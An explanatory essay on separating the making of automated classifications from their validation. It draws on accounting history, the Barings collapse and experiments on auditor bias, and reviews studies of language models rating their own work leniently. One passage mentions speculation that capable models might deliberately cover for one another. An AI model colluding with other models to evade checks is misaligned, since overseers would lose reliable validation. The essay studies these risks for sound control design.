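# Separating the making of automated decisions from their validation

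## What separation of duties is, and how treasuries, auditors and banks came to require it

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no single party can both commit an error or fraud and conceal it. Treasury officials, accountants and bankers developed the practice to protect money, and computer scientists adopted it in the 1970s and 1980s to protect data. It also applies to automated decisions, in which a computer system assigns a classification (a label or score) to a person, payment or post, and somebody acts on the result. Classifications can be wrong, so somebody has to check them, and separation of duties requires that this be someone other than the party that made them.

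Suppose a policyholder claims £4,000 to replace a kitchen floor after a burst pipe. The insurer runs the claim through a statistical model, which gives it a fraud score of 87 out of 100, and the insurer withholds payment on every claim that scores above 80. The model is the generator, meaning the person, model or team that produces the classification. The validator is the investigator who then visits the kitchen, reads the plumber's invoice and decides whether the insurer may rely on the fraud label. If an adjuster had marked the claim as suspicious instead, the adjuster would be the generator, and the insurer would need a validator just as much.

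The investigator is doing case validation, which means checking one classification before or after it takes effect. System validation means checking whether the model should be in use at all, including what past claims the developers built it from, how often its high scores turn out to be right, and whether it suits household claims as well as the motor claims it began with. An insurer needs both, because a sound model still errs on particular claims, and an investigator who corrects claims one at a time may never notice that every address in a recently flooded postcode gets a high score.

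A classification of this kind can be wrong in two ways. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims in a year, of which 200 are fraudulent. The 500 claims that score above 80 are labelled as fraud, but only 150 of them are fraudulent. The other 350 are honest claims wrongly labelled as fraud, or false positives. The 50 fraudulent claims that scored 80 or less are false negatives. About 350 customers wait for money the insurer owes them, while the insurer pays out on 50 frauds. An investigator who sees only the 500 flagged claims can find all the false positives but can't find the false negatives, because the insurer has paid those claims and closed the files.

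### Four duties and the test behind them

Accountants keep four duties apart. Authorising means deciding that a transaction may go ahead. Holding assets, or custody, means having the cash or stock, or the power to move it. Recording means writing the transaction in the books. Reconciling means comparing the books with something outside them, such as a cash count or a bank statement. Some textbooks list only three duties and treat reconciling as part of recording. This is unfortunate, because reconciling is the only one of the four that can show the records to be false.

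Separation of duties deters theft by making it harder to hide, since most people will not steal if they cannot hide it. A cashier who opens the post and also keeps the customers' ledger can pocket a cheque for £500 and mark the customer's debt as settled. Nobody chases the customer for payment, and the customer, having paid, has no reason to complain. If a second clerk keeps the ledger, the cashier can still pocket the cheque, but the clerk will send the customer a reminder, the customer will reply with proof of payment, and the theft will be discovered.

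An accountant therefore tests any arrangement of jobs by asking whether one person could both commit an error and conceal it. The concealment need not be deliberate. If a clerk misreads 1,500 as 5,100, enters it, and later checks the entry from memory or from notes made in the same sitting, the figures will match and the mistake will stay hidden.

### The Treasury Act of 1789

The U.S. Congress divided the four duties among named officers when it founded the Treasury Department on 2 September 1789. The Act created a Secretary, a Comptroller, an Auditor, a Treasurer and a Register. The Treasurer kept the money and could pay it out only on a warrant (a written order to pay) drawn by the Secretary, countersigned by the Comptroller and recorded by the Register. The Comptroller was to countersign only warrants that the law allowed.

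A corrupt Secretary could draw a warrant in favour of a friend, but the friend would get nothing until the Comptroller had also signed it. A corrupt Treasurer could take money from the vault, but there would be no matching warrant in the Register's books, and the Secretary and the Comptroller could each inspect the money he held at any time. Congress also made a receipt for incoming money valid only if the Treasurer endorsed it on a warrant signed by the Secretary, so the Treasurer could not take in public funds that nobody else knew about.

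Transactions were also checked afterwards. The Treasurer submitted his accounts to the Comptroller every quarter and laid copies before both houses on the third day of each session. Other people who handled public money sent their accounts to the Auditor, who examined them and certified the balance, and the Comptroller then decided on them. Anyone dissatisfied with the Auditor's settlement had six months to appeal.

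The appeal, however, went to the Comptroller, the officer who already had the power to decide the account. He also countersigned payments that he would later review in the Treasurer's quarterly accounts. Congress had thoroughly separated the Secretary from the Treasurer but left the Comptroller partly reviewing his own work. Besides separating duties, Congress required the Treasurer to give a bond of $150,000 and barred all officers of the department from engaging in trade, owning a share in a ship, or buying public land or public securities. Violators faced a $3,000 fine and removal from office, and half the fine went to any private informer whose evidence led to a conviction.

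Congress kept the warrant rule in *An Act to provide for the better Organization of the Treasury* (1846), reciting it from the 1789 text and adding provisions to help the Treasurer carry it out.

### Internal check, and auditors who may not audit themselves

In nineteenth-century Britain, companies came to face the same problem as governments. Shareholders who had never seen the mill or railway they owned hired professional auditors to examine its accounts, and the auditors soon found that they could not check every entry. Lawrence Dicksee's *Auditing* (1892), which became a standard text, told auditors to examine the client's system of internal check, in which each clerk's work passes routinely to another clerk who cannot do the next job properly without noticing a mistake in the last one. If the system was good, the auditor could test part of the books and rely on the office's own checks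 for the rest.

Internal check gives the checker a reason to get it right that the countersignature of 1789 did not. The Comptroller looked at a warrant in order to approve it, whereas the ledger clerk in Dicksee's kind of office needs the cashier's figures for his own work and checks them as a by-product.

The English case *In re Kingston Cotton Mill* (1896) illustrates how internal check fails. For years the mill's manager overstated the stock of cotton and yarn in certificates he signed himself, and the auditors copied his figures into the balance sheet. He both held the assets and vouched for the record of them. The Court of Appeal cleared the auditors, holding that they could rely on a responsible officer of the company when nothing had aroused their suspicion.

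By then the auditor had become the outside check on the whole company, which raised the question of whether the auditor was independent. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, has an independence rule that it recast in 2000. Under the rule, the SEC considers whether a relationship or service gives the accountant an interest in common or in conflict with the client, puts the accountant in the position of auditing his or her own work, or leads the accountant to act as the client's manager, employee or advocate. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, Congress turned much of this into a list of prohibitions in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A firm that audits a public company may not keep that company's books, design its financial information systems or value its assets.

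The accountants' international code of ethics defines a "self-review threat" as the risk that accountants will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement, made by themselves or a colleague in the same firm, when they have to rely on it in a later task. The code treats this as a threat even when the accountant is honest. Of all the historical rules, this one comes closest to what someone checking classifications needs, because it covers judgements as well as cash. For example, if a firm values a client's patents at $30 million and then audits the client's balance sheet, the people best placed to question that figure are the ones who assigned it, even though no money has gone missing.

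### Clark and Wilson on what balanced books cannot show

Computer security began with the US Defense Department's efforts to stop secrets from leaking, and the department's criteria for secure computers were mainly about who could read what. One early exception was a much-cited survey from 1975, in which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed "separation of privilege" among eight design principles for protecting information. They credited Roger Needham with the observation that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one, because no single accident or breach of trust can open it. In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, published the first full translation of accounting practice into computing. They compared military and commercial security policy and argued that businesses care less about secrecy than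 about integrity, by which they meant keeping data free of fraud and error.

Clark and Wilson distinguished between internal and external consistency. Data are internally consistent when the records agree with each other. Double-entry bookkeeping is the classic way to check this. Bookkeepers enter every transaction twice, once as a debit and once as a credit, and if the totals differ, somebody has made a mistake. Data are externally consistent when the records agree with the world, so that if the inventory lists 40 desks, there are 40 desks in the warehouse. A computer can enforce internal consistency by itself because it needs only the records. Clark and Wilson concluded that a computer cannot ordinarily verify external consistency directly, and that businesses secure it indirectly by separating duties among people.

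Their example is a purchase in four steps. Someone authorises the order, someone records the arrival of the goods, someone records the arrival of the invoice, and someone authorises payment, which may happen only when the earlier steps are complete. If one employee does all four, a simple fraud becomes possible. The employee orders £10,000 of desks from a company that does not exist, records a delivery that never took place, enters a fake invoice and approves the payment. In the ledger, cash falls by £10,000 and furniture rises by £10,000. The books balance, so checking them against each other will not reveal that the desks don't exist.

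If a different person handles each step, the fraud fails when the goods are due to be received. The receiving clerk has seen no delivery, so he records none, and the payment cannot go ahead. This works because the clerk can see what was delivered and the others cannot. If he fills in the receipt by copying the quantity from the order, the check fails because he adds no information, even though he is a separate person.

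Clark and Wilson also applied the idea to the programs that change the data. In their model, users work with protected data only through approved programs. Someone must certify that each program leaves the data in a valid state, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. Under the basic separation rule, a person who may create or certify such a program may not run it, at least on live data. This prevents a programmer from writing a payment routine with a private exception and then running it, so a bad program does harm only if a second person runs it.

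They acknowledged that separation fails when the separated people collude. They thought the method had nonetheless worked well in practice, and suggested assigning people to tasks at random to make collusion harder to arrange.

The paper quickly prompted a workshop, which two computing societies and two US government bodies held in October 1987 at Bentley College in Massachusetts. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, the aim was to build a model of information integrity on the paper's foundation. Practitioners objected that the paper's rules were narrower than good practice. Nash and Poland, of the British company Gamma Secure Systems, described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that separated duties under a sensible, well-defined policy but still failed to meet Clark and Wilson's rules. They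 also drew attention to policies of dynamic separation, in which nobody has a fixed role as maker or checker. For example, any of ten clerks may enter a payment and any of them may approve one, but no clerk may approve a payment they entered themselves, so the system has to record who did what to each item.

Banks call a simple version of this the maker-checker rule, or the four-eyes principle. A maker enters a payment, a loan or a change of address, and a checker reviews it. The entry takes effect only when the checker approves it, and the software does not accept approval from the maker's own login. Bank supervisors also ask for a wider separation of duties, under the internal control principle of the Basel Committee, the body in which they agree common standards. Better Regulation's *Principle 26* (2024) reprints the text in effect since April 2024, which requires supervisors to make sure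 that a bank separates committing the bank, paying out its funds and accounting. Supervisors have since required independent checks of banks' statistical models as well.

### Barings, where one man ran both sides

Barings, a London merchant bank founded in 1762, failed on 26 February 1995 and is the standard example of what happens without separation of duties. The Board of Banking Supervision published the findings of the official inquiry in its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, set them out to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1995), and the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) gives a fuller summary.

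Nick Leeson ran Barings Futures Singapore, a small subsidiary. He had authority to trade between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, buying a contract on one and selling the same contract on the other to earn the small difference in price, which carries little risk because the two positions cancel out. In fact he placed large one-way bets on Japanese shares and bonds. He was head trader, and he was also in charge of the back office, the department that settles trades and keeps the paperwork. (The dates differ a little: in Clarke's statement Leeson joined the subsidiary as general manager and head trader in 1992, while Kong, in *Collapse of Barings*, a history for Singapore's National Library, dates his appointment as general manager, with charge of both offices, to June 1993.)

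Leeson booked the bad trades to account 88888, which he had opened for the subsidiary in July 1992 to record inexperienced staff's mistaken trades. Maitland Chambers's summary of *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand* (2003), a later lawsuit against the subsidiary's auditors, describes the bookkeeping. Leeson had the account left out of the trading reports sent to London. In most months from February 1993, he had false entries made on the last day to bring its balance to zero, then had them reversed the next day. He also adjusted the prices of legitimate trades to make them look more profitable, with account 88888 bearing the cost. According to an official report quoted in The Independent, his staff had standing instructions to shred one copy of the account's paperwork and give him the other.

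Leeson's two jobs failed the accountants' test, because he could commit an error as a trader and conceal it as head of settlements. A trader who did not also run settlements might have lost as much money in a week, but a settlements clerk who reported to someone else would have compared the day's trades with the exchange's statement and found contracts that belonged to no client.

Concealment made the loss far larger. It was more than £20 million by the end of 1993 and more than £200 million by the end of 1994, while the draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million. The group's capital was then about £350 million, and the Reserve Bank of Australia observes that the bank might have survived if the loss had been discovered at that point. Two months later the loss was £827 million, or £927 million with the cost of closing the positions. A quarter of the gross loss fell on a single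 day, so a yearly or even a monthly check is a slow way to catch losses of this kind.

The zero balance illustrates Clark and Wilson's point. Deloitte & Touche, who audited the subsidiary for 1992 and 1993, verified the balances, and the judge held that they were entitled to assume that an account with a zero balance had no open positions. Their procedure would have caught any unauthorised trading unless the trader had fraudulently brought the balance to zero. But they were negligent in accepting a payment that arrived on 1 October 1992 as though it had come in on 30 September, and in not pursuing an imbalance in the 1993 accounts that would have led them to positions no customer had confirmed.

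Barings' internal auditors visited Singapore in July and August 1994 and recommended that Leeson give up the back office. Management did not carry this out, according to Kong because they valued his experience and the profits he appeared to earn. The London office kept sending him money, £742 million by the end according to The Independent, with no independent check on the requests. Barings seemed to be lending clients more than £300 million against about £31 million of collateral, and nobody asked why. Coopers & Lybrand in Singapore, auditors for 1994, thought the subsidiary's controls satisfactory, which Clarke found hard to reconcile with one man running both offices. A settlements clerk on loan from London finally spotted the discrepancy on 23 February 1995.

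The Board of Banking Supervision drew five lessons for managers, among them that "clear segregation of duties is fundamental to any effective control system". However, the judge in the auditors' case found that small brokers in Singapore usually had one person in charge of both trading and settlement, and that this raised the risk of unauthorised trading only to a minimal extent. He was deciding what a reasonable auditor should have noticed in 1992 and 1993, not everything the double role made possible, and he also held the company at fault for failing to supervise Leeson's settlements department. But other small brokers evidently combined the roles without disaster, and a single check in London on the requests for cash could have exposed Leeson even with the double role in place. Barings is therefore good evidence of how concealment works when one person holds both jobs, but weak evidence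 of how often that arrangement leads to disaster.

### From ledgers to labels

A classification such as "Claim 4471: probable fraud" is a database record, and it can fail to match the world just as an entry for 40 desks can. The insurer's system can check that the score lies between 0 and 100, that the claim number exists and that every claim above 80 has a hold on payment. These checks test only internal consistency, so a database full of false accusations could pass them. To learn whether the claim is fraudulent, somebody has to look outside the record, by inspecting the kitchen floor or asking the plumber. This part of Clark and Wilson's argument applies fully to classifications. A validator who looks only at the score and the data that produced it is comparing the record with itself, as the receiving clerk does when he copies the order.

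The test of commission and concealment also applies here, though errors can stay hidden without anyone at the insurer forging month-end entries. A claim wrongly labelled as fraud stays hidden because the customer gives up, or because the insurer counts the refused claim as confirmed fraud and the developers use it to build next year's model. Missed fraud stays hidden because nobody reopens a claim that the insurer has paid.

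Most of the older rules assume someone like Leeson, who had reasons to deceive. A fraud-scoring model has no such reasons. The people around it may, such as a vendor who wants the contract renewed or a manager with a savings target, and the older rules apply to them unchanged. The danger from the model itself is error. A second person makes theft harder simply because the thief would have to recruit them, but a second person or model helps with error only by seeing what the generator missed. Two honest parties can miss the same thing even if they have never communicated.

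Disagreements about automated decisions are also harder to settle. When a cashier's books are in doubt, an auditor can count the cash in the drawer, and the bank sends a statement without being asked. An insurer receives no similar record of which claims were fraudulent. It has to pay for an investigation, which takes weeks and may not produce an answer, and a validator can often offer only a better-informed judgement than the generator's.

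## Why the maker of a classification is a poor judge of it

Suppose an adjuster at the insurer marks claim 4471 as probable fraud, and a week later her manager asks her to check the label. She knows the file better than anyone, but there are four reasons not to rely on her answer. She may gain if the label stands, perhaps because detected fraud counts towards her bonus (interest). She has already decided that the customer is lying, so she may read a late invoice as further proof (commitment). If she didn't know that a water main had burst in the customer's street when she marked the claim, she probably still doesn't know (shared ignorance). And if she was wrong, she holds the papers that would show it and could withhold them (concealment).

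Interest and deliberate concealment are problems of people, including those who build, sell and run software. Shared ignorance affects every generator, human or machine. Commitment affects people, and experiments have found something very like it in language models. These are programs trained on large amounts of text, and they can read a claim file and write an assessment of it. Commitment doesn't affect an ordinary scoring model, because it computes 87 from the same data however often the insurer runs it.

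The reasons are worth separating because they need different remedies. If the insurer abolishes the bonus, the adjuster no longer has a stake in the label, but she still knows nothing about the water main.

### Interest and commitment in people

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors at a Big Four accounting firm five short cases in which the accounting rules left the right answer unclear. They told half the auditors that the company in the case had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. If the role made no difference, a gap that large would occur about four times in a hundred. The cases were hypothetical, so nobody stood to gain from approving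 the accounting.

Eight percentage points is a modest effect, but these auditors had unusual reasons to be strict. The consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and their firm had recently hired them all from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had shut down after it was convicted of obstructing justice.

A second experiment tested how much of the bias comes from money. Its 112 participants worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same material about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients in an open report, then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent whose private figure came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3. A slanted private figure could therefore only cost the agent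 money. The sellers' agents nonetheless valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

Some of the agents worked for a fixed fee, some for a payment that depended on the sale price, and some in the hope that the client would give them more business. These arrangements made no significant difference to the private valuations, but with 56 agents spread over six combinations of side and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, bias persisted without a financial motive, since the agents on a fixed fee gained nothing from a high or a low price. In a third experiment, where every agent had a fixed fee, the averages were $16.5 million and $11.3 million.

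The researchers think this bias arises because people who have argued for one side remember that side's arguments most easily when they later try to be neutral. They may also change their beliefs to match what they have said, which is more comfortable than feeling like a hypocrite. An adjuster who rechecks her own fraud label is in a similar position, although she has only her earlier answer to defend, while the agents also had a client.

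Honest effort doesn't solve this, because people underestimate their own bias. Buyers' agents in the second experiment thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but the valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the third, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% of the valuations were. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their noticing. The experimental results support the accountants' rule on self-review threats.

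### Language models rating their own answers

A conversation with a language model alternates between the user's turns and the model's. The model produces each of its turns from the text of the conversation so far, called the context. An experimenter can therefore present the same piece of work either as something the user pasted in or as something the model just wrote.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, did this with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the part of the study closest to case validation, models wrote patches (small changes to a program's code) to fix faults that users of real software had reported. The software's own tests then showed whether each patch worked, so the researchers knew the right answer without relying on anyone's opinion. The models also rated how likely each patch was to be correct, on a scale up to ten, in three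 arrangements:

- In a fresh context, the patch appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation.
- In the previous-turn arrangement, the patch stood in the conversation as the model's own last reply, and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the same-turn arrangement, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ratings score 1 and random ratings score 0.5. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model saw the patch in a fresh context. When the model saw the patch as its own, the AUROC was 0.92 in the previous-turn arrangement and 0.89 in the same-turn arrangement. The ratings therefore put about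 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a fresh context, compared with about 8 and 11 in the other two arrangements.

The ratings rose most for the patches that failed, which is harder to correct than a uniform rise. Suppose a working patch gets 8 and a failing patch gets 4. If both ratings rise by one point, the user can raise the pass mark to compensate. But if only the failing patch's rating rises, to 7, there is much less room for a pass mark between them.

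The leniency came from a model rating work it had really produced, not from the layout of the conversation. Khullar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate patches written by GPT-5 while the conversation presented them as Claude's own, and the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn arrangements. A company that tests a self-checking model on other models' work, which is the convenient way to do it, will therefore overestimate how well the check works.

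Moving the patch into a new conversation reduced the bias, but two simple remedies did not work. In a related test, where models rated how risky a piece of code was, the researchers told each model either that it had written the code or that another model had. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, so telling a model that the work is someone else's is unlikely to help much. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before it answered did not consistently reduce the bias either.

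These tests were short and simple, their newest models date from August 2025, and the AUROC figures seem to be based only on GPT-5's patches. The bias was weaker and less consistent when models judged essays and exam-style questions. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found a similar effect by planting the same mistake in either the user's message or the model's own turn and checking whether the model still reached the right answer. If a model recovers from 80 of 100 mistakes in the user's message but from only 28 of the same mistakes in its own turn, its "blind spot" is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average blind spot across 14 models was 64.5%.

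Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The example answers that developers use to train these models seldom contain a mistake followed by a correction, so the models rarely produce corrections. The cause differs from an adjuster's reluctance to admit an error, though the result is similar. Tsui's explanation also fits the finding that "reasoning" models, whose training includes many corrected mistakes, showed little or no blind spot. That finding seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding about extra reasoning, but the tasks were different. Tsui's models had to continue to a correct answer, mostly in mathematics, while the models Khullar and colleagues tested had to grade finished work.

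Findings about labels disagree more directly. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 and then rate the selections on a seven-point scale. Selections labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, and those labelled as another model's averaged about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. Both this shift of 0.4 on a seven-point scale and the other team's shift of up to 0.5 on a ten-point scale are small, though the two teams describe their results very differently. Removing the author's name before a check is easy and probably helps a little.

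### Models that prefer their own text

Self-attribution bias occurs when a model rates the same piece of work differently because it appears as the model's own. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own text when comparing several, and it can occur even in a fresh context with no names attached. Self-preference would matter if the insurer asked a language model to choose between its own assessment of a claim and the adjuster's.

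In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all now old models, each disproportionately favoured their own summaries of news articles over summaries by people or by the other models. GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the models' preference for it grew correspondingly.

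Such findings may not show bias, since a model may prefer its own answer because it is the best one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used problems with checkable answers to separate deserved preference from bias, and according to Chae and colleagues, much of the stronger models' preference was deserved. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) compared how different models judged the same answer. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing which model had written each answer reduced the average gap by only 0.09 places.

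This shows that models rank their own work differently from how others rank it, but not which ranking is right. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, and a model that disagrees with seven others could still be correct.

Ansari and colleagues suspect that the models are responding to familiar style, formatting and ways of reasoning. The story experiment fits this. The models there chose from ready-made sentences, so they had no style of their own to favour, and Chae and colleagues found no self-preference on the average score after allowing for the quality of the selections and excluding two models that gave almost everything the same marks. Recognition may also play a part. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a coding test, the preference was stronger where the model identified the output as its own. So for classifications,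 self-preference is probably a greater danger when the validator reads a written justification than when it sees only a label or a score.

### Shared ignorance

The adjuster wouldn't learn about the water main from any of the remedies so far. Rerunning the scoring model wouldn't help either, because if the insurer has no data on burst mains, claim 4471 will score 87 again.

With a language model it is harder to tell ignorance from commitment, since either could explain why it misses a mistake. Tsui separated the two by planting errors. If a model corrects a mistake in the user's message but misses the same mistake in its own turn, ignorance can't explain the miss. But planted errors are often easier to catch than real ones, so Tsui also took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui treats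 the rest as ambiguous, because the models might have caught some of them under other conditions. Even so, the models missed about nine in ten of these mistakes when they were presented as someone else's, which suggests that a fresh context will often not be enough.

Stronger models may be worse at correcting their own mistakes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own mistakes, without outside help, at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger model. The suggested explanation is that a strong model has already avoided the shallow mistakes, and the deeper ones that remain are harder for it to catch on review. The comparison covers only a few models, and the explanation is a hypothesis, but it is plausible because a careful adjuster's remaining errors are also likely to be the ones she can't see.

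In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested the effect of a fresh context more directly by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. A model reviewing them in a new session found 27% of the errors, and 31.5% of its complaints were justified. A single review in the session that had produced the work found 28%, with 26% of complaints justified. A second review in that same session found 23%, with 21% justified. On a score combining the two measures, the new session clearly beat the second review but did not reliably beat the first. The exact figures deserve little weight, because Song is a single author who tested one model and had to discard one run whose records could not be verified, but all three arrangements missed most of the errors.

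A separate validator with the same training and the same file may share the generator's gaps. How to choose a validator that makes different mistakes and how to calculate the benefit are separate questions.

### Concealment

Someone who checks their own classification also decides what evidence the check leaves behind. The adjuster chooses whether to call the plumber, how many times to try, and whether to write "no answer" or "line busy, try again Monday". Anyone who reviews the claim later will have only her notes. She can hide a mistake by leaving out one phone call, perhaps without thinking of it as hiding anything, whereas Leeson needed false entries and a shredder to hide his losses at Barings.

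Khullar and colleagues think it unlikely that the leniency they measured was caused by models covering for one another on purpose, which researchers have speculated very capable language models might one day do. But they point out that the consequences are similar. A model that wrongly approves its own fraud label adds the word "confirmed" to the file. The claim then looks safer than one that nobody has checked, and the next reviewer may be swayed by the word or skip the claim.

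### What self-checking is good for

There are good reasons to check your own work. The maker knows what the work was supposed to do, which parts were difficult and where they guessed. Self-checking is also quick and can catch a mistake before it harms anyone. A developer who runs a new scoring program on fifty old claims will find a misplaced decimal point in minutes, whereas an outside reviewer might need a day just to understand the program. It would be wasteful to send validators work full of errors that the maker could have removed.

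Language models can check themselves to some extent too. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that every model tested recovered from some of the errors planted in its own reasoning, though all but one still did noticeably worse than without the errors. Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after a planted mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. In the patch experiment, starting a new conversation brought the AUROC back to 0.99. A company that has a model check its own output should at least run the check in a new conversation, without the exchange that produced the answer.

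None of this means other people can rely on a self-check. The customer waiting for £4,000, the insurer's manager and the regulator can't see how the adjuster reread the file. A careful recheck and a lenient one both end in the word "confirmed", and she may not know which she has done. A fresh context removes much of the bias in a language model's ratings but gives it no new facts, and the people who run the model may still have an interest in the result. The insurer should therefore expect adjusters and developers to check their own work, but should count this as part of making the classification and have someone else validate it.

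## Listing the duties in an automated decision and finding those that must not be combined

Suppose a benefits agency pays unemployment benefit on 20,000 claims a year. A model gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100, and an investigator looks into every claim that scores above 70. The agency may think it has only two duties to separate, scoring and investigating, but there are at least ten:

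1. Labelling the training data, which means deciding which past claims count as fraud so that developers can build the model from them.
2. Building the model.
3. Setting the threshold above which a score leads to an investigation.
4. Scoring a claim.
5. Confirming it, which means deciding whether the claimant committed fraud.
6. Acting on it by stopping payments, demanding money back or imposing a penalty.
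7. Recording the score, the decision, the reasons and the action.
8. Hearing the claimant's appeal.
9. Validating the system and reporting how accurate it is.
10. Approving changes to the model, the threshold or the letters that claimants receive.

The next step is to write down who performs each duty, by name where possible, because one person may hold two job titles. If software performs a duty, the list should name whoever can change the software rather than "the system". Two programs that the same developer can change count as one party.

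### Output, decision and action

A score of 87 is an output, the finding that the claimant committed fraud is a decision, and taking £50 a week from her benefit is an action. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) treat these as separate events, each with its own control. They are discussing AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out with tools such as a payment system. They argue that a system has no governance if it passes the model's text straight to the program that carries it out.

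Any of the three can go wrong even when the one before it was right. The score may fairly reflect the data when the claimant only misunderstood a form. The investigator may be right about the fraud, but a clerk may then take the money from someone with a similar name. Testing the model would not reveal either mistake.

The agency controls the output by comparing scores with what turned out to be true. It controls the decision by having somebody examine evidence beyond the score. To control the action, it needs to check, just before money moves, that a confirmed decision exists, names this claimant and still stands. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that an agent which checks its permission at the first step and acts at the fifth may rely on permission that has lapsed. Similarly, a deduction that the agency scheduled in March could go ahead in June even though the claimant won her appeal in May.

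### Finding the pairs

Ten duties make 45 pairs, and one party can safely hold both duties in most of them. A pair is risky if one duty exists to catch mistakes in the other, or supplies the evidence that would reveal them, because a party with both duties could commit an error and conceal it. The table lists the pairs that the benefits agency should separate. Static separation means that one party may never hold both duties, while dynamic separation allows a party to hold both, but not on the same case.

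| Duties to keep apart | What can happen if one party holds both | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model and scoring live claims | A developer writes in an exception for a friend's claim, then runs it | Static |
| Building the model and validating the system | The developer tests only for faults he has already thought of | Static |
| Labelling the training data and validating the system | A mistaken idea of fraud goes into both the model and the test, and looks like accuracy | Static |
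| Setting the threshold and reporting accuracy | A manager chooses the threshold and the measure that make her figures look best | Static |
| Proposing a change and approving it | A faulty change goes live without a second look | Dynamic |
| Scoring a claim and confirming it | The confirmation repeats the score and adds no evidence | Static |
| Confirming a claim and acting on it | An officer invents a fraud finding and collects the money | Dynamic |
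| Confirming a claim and hearing the appeal | The officer judges her own finding | Dynamic |
| Confirming claims and supplying the labels used to measure the model | Investigators who trust the score too much make the model look accurate | Dynamic |
| Acting on a claim and recording it | Someone who stops the wrong payment can alter the record | Static |

The first row is Clark and Wilson's rule that whoever writes a program may not run it on live data. Agencies often overlook the need to separate setting the threshold from measuring accuracy, because setting a threshold looks like a technical detail. Suppose 400 of the 20,000 claims are fraudulent. With the threshold at 70, the model flags 1,000 claims, of which 300 are fraudulent, so it is wrong about 700 honest claims and 100 fraudulent ones, and its accuracy is 96%. If the manager raises the threshold to 90, the model flags 200 claims,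 of which 120 are fraudulent, so it is wrong about 80 honest claims and 280 fraudulent ones, and its accuracy is 98.2%. She can truthfully report an improvement while the agency misses nearly three times as much fraud. The higher threshold may still be the better choice, since it spares 620 honest people an investigation. But somebody else should choose the measures before she sets the threshold, and should report both kinds of error.

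Agencies also tend to overlook the conflict between confirming flagged claims and supplying the labels used to measure the model, because reusing investigators' findings as labels costs nothing extra. Suppose investigators confirm 270 of 300 flagged claims as fraudulent, but only 150 are. The agency will report that 90% of its flags are right when the true figure is 50%, because it has measured how often investigators agree with the score. Another investigator should relabel a sample of the claims without seeing the score or the first finding.

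### When to use static and when to use dynamic separation

Static separation suits duties that affect every case at once. The manager's threshold applies to all 20,000 claims, so she could not report on any of them without reporting on her own choice. The same is true of the developer of the agency's only fraud model. A bank with a dozen models could use dynamic separation instead, letting developers validate each other's models.

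Dynamic separation suits a small staff with many similar cases. If six investigators split permanently into three who confirm claims and three who hear appeals, two absences can bring the appeals almost to a halt. Letting all six do both is more practical, as long as nobody hears an appeal against their own finding. Nash and Poland make the same argument about a purchasing department, where officers who verify invoices should be able to help the clerks enter them when there is a backlog. Software that checks only job roles can't support this safely, because once officers may both enter and verify invoices, it can't stop one officer from doing both to the same invoice.

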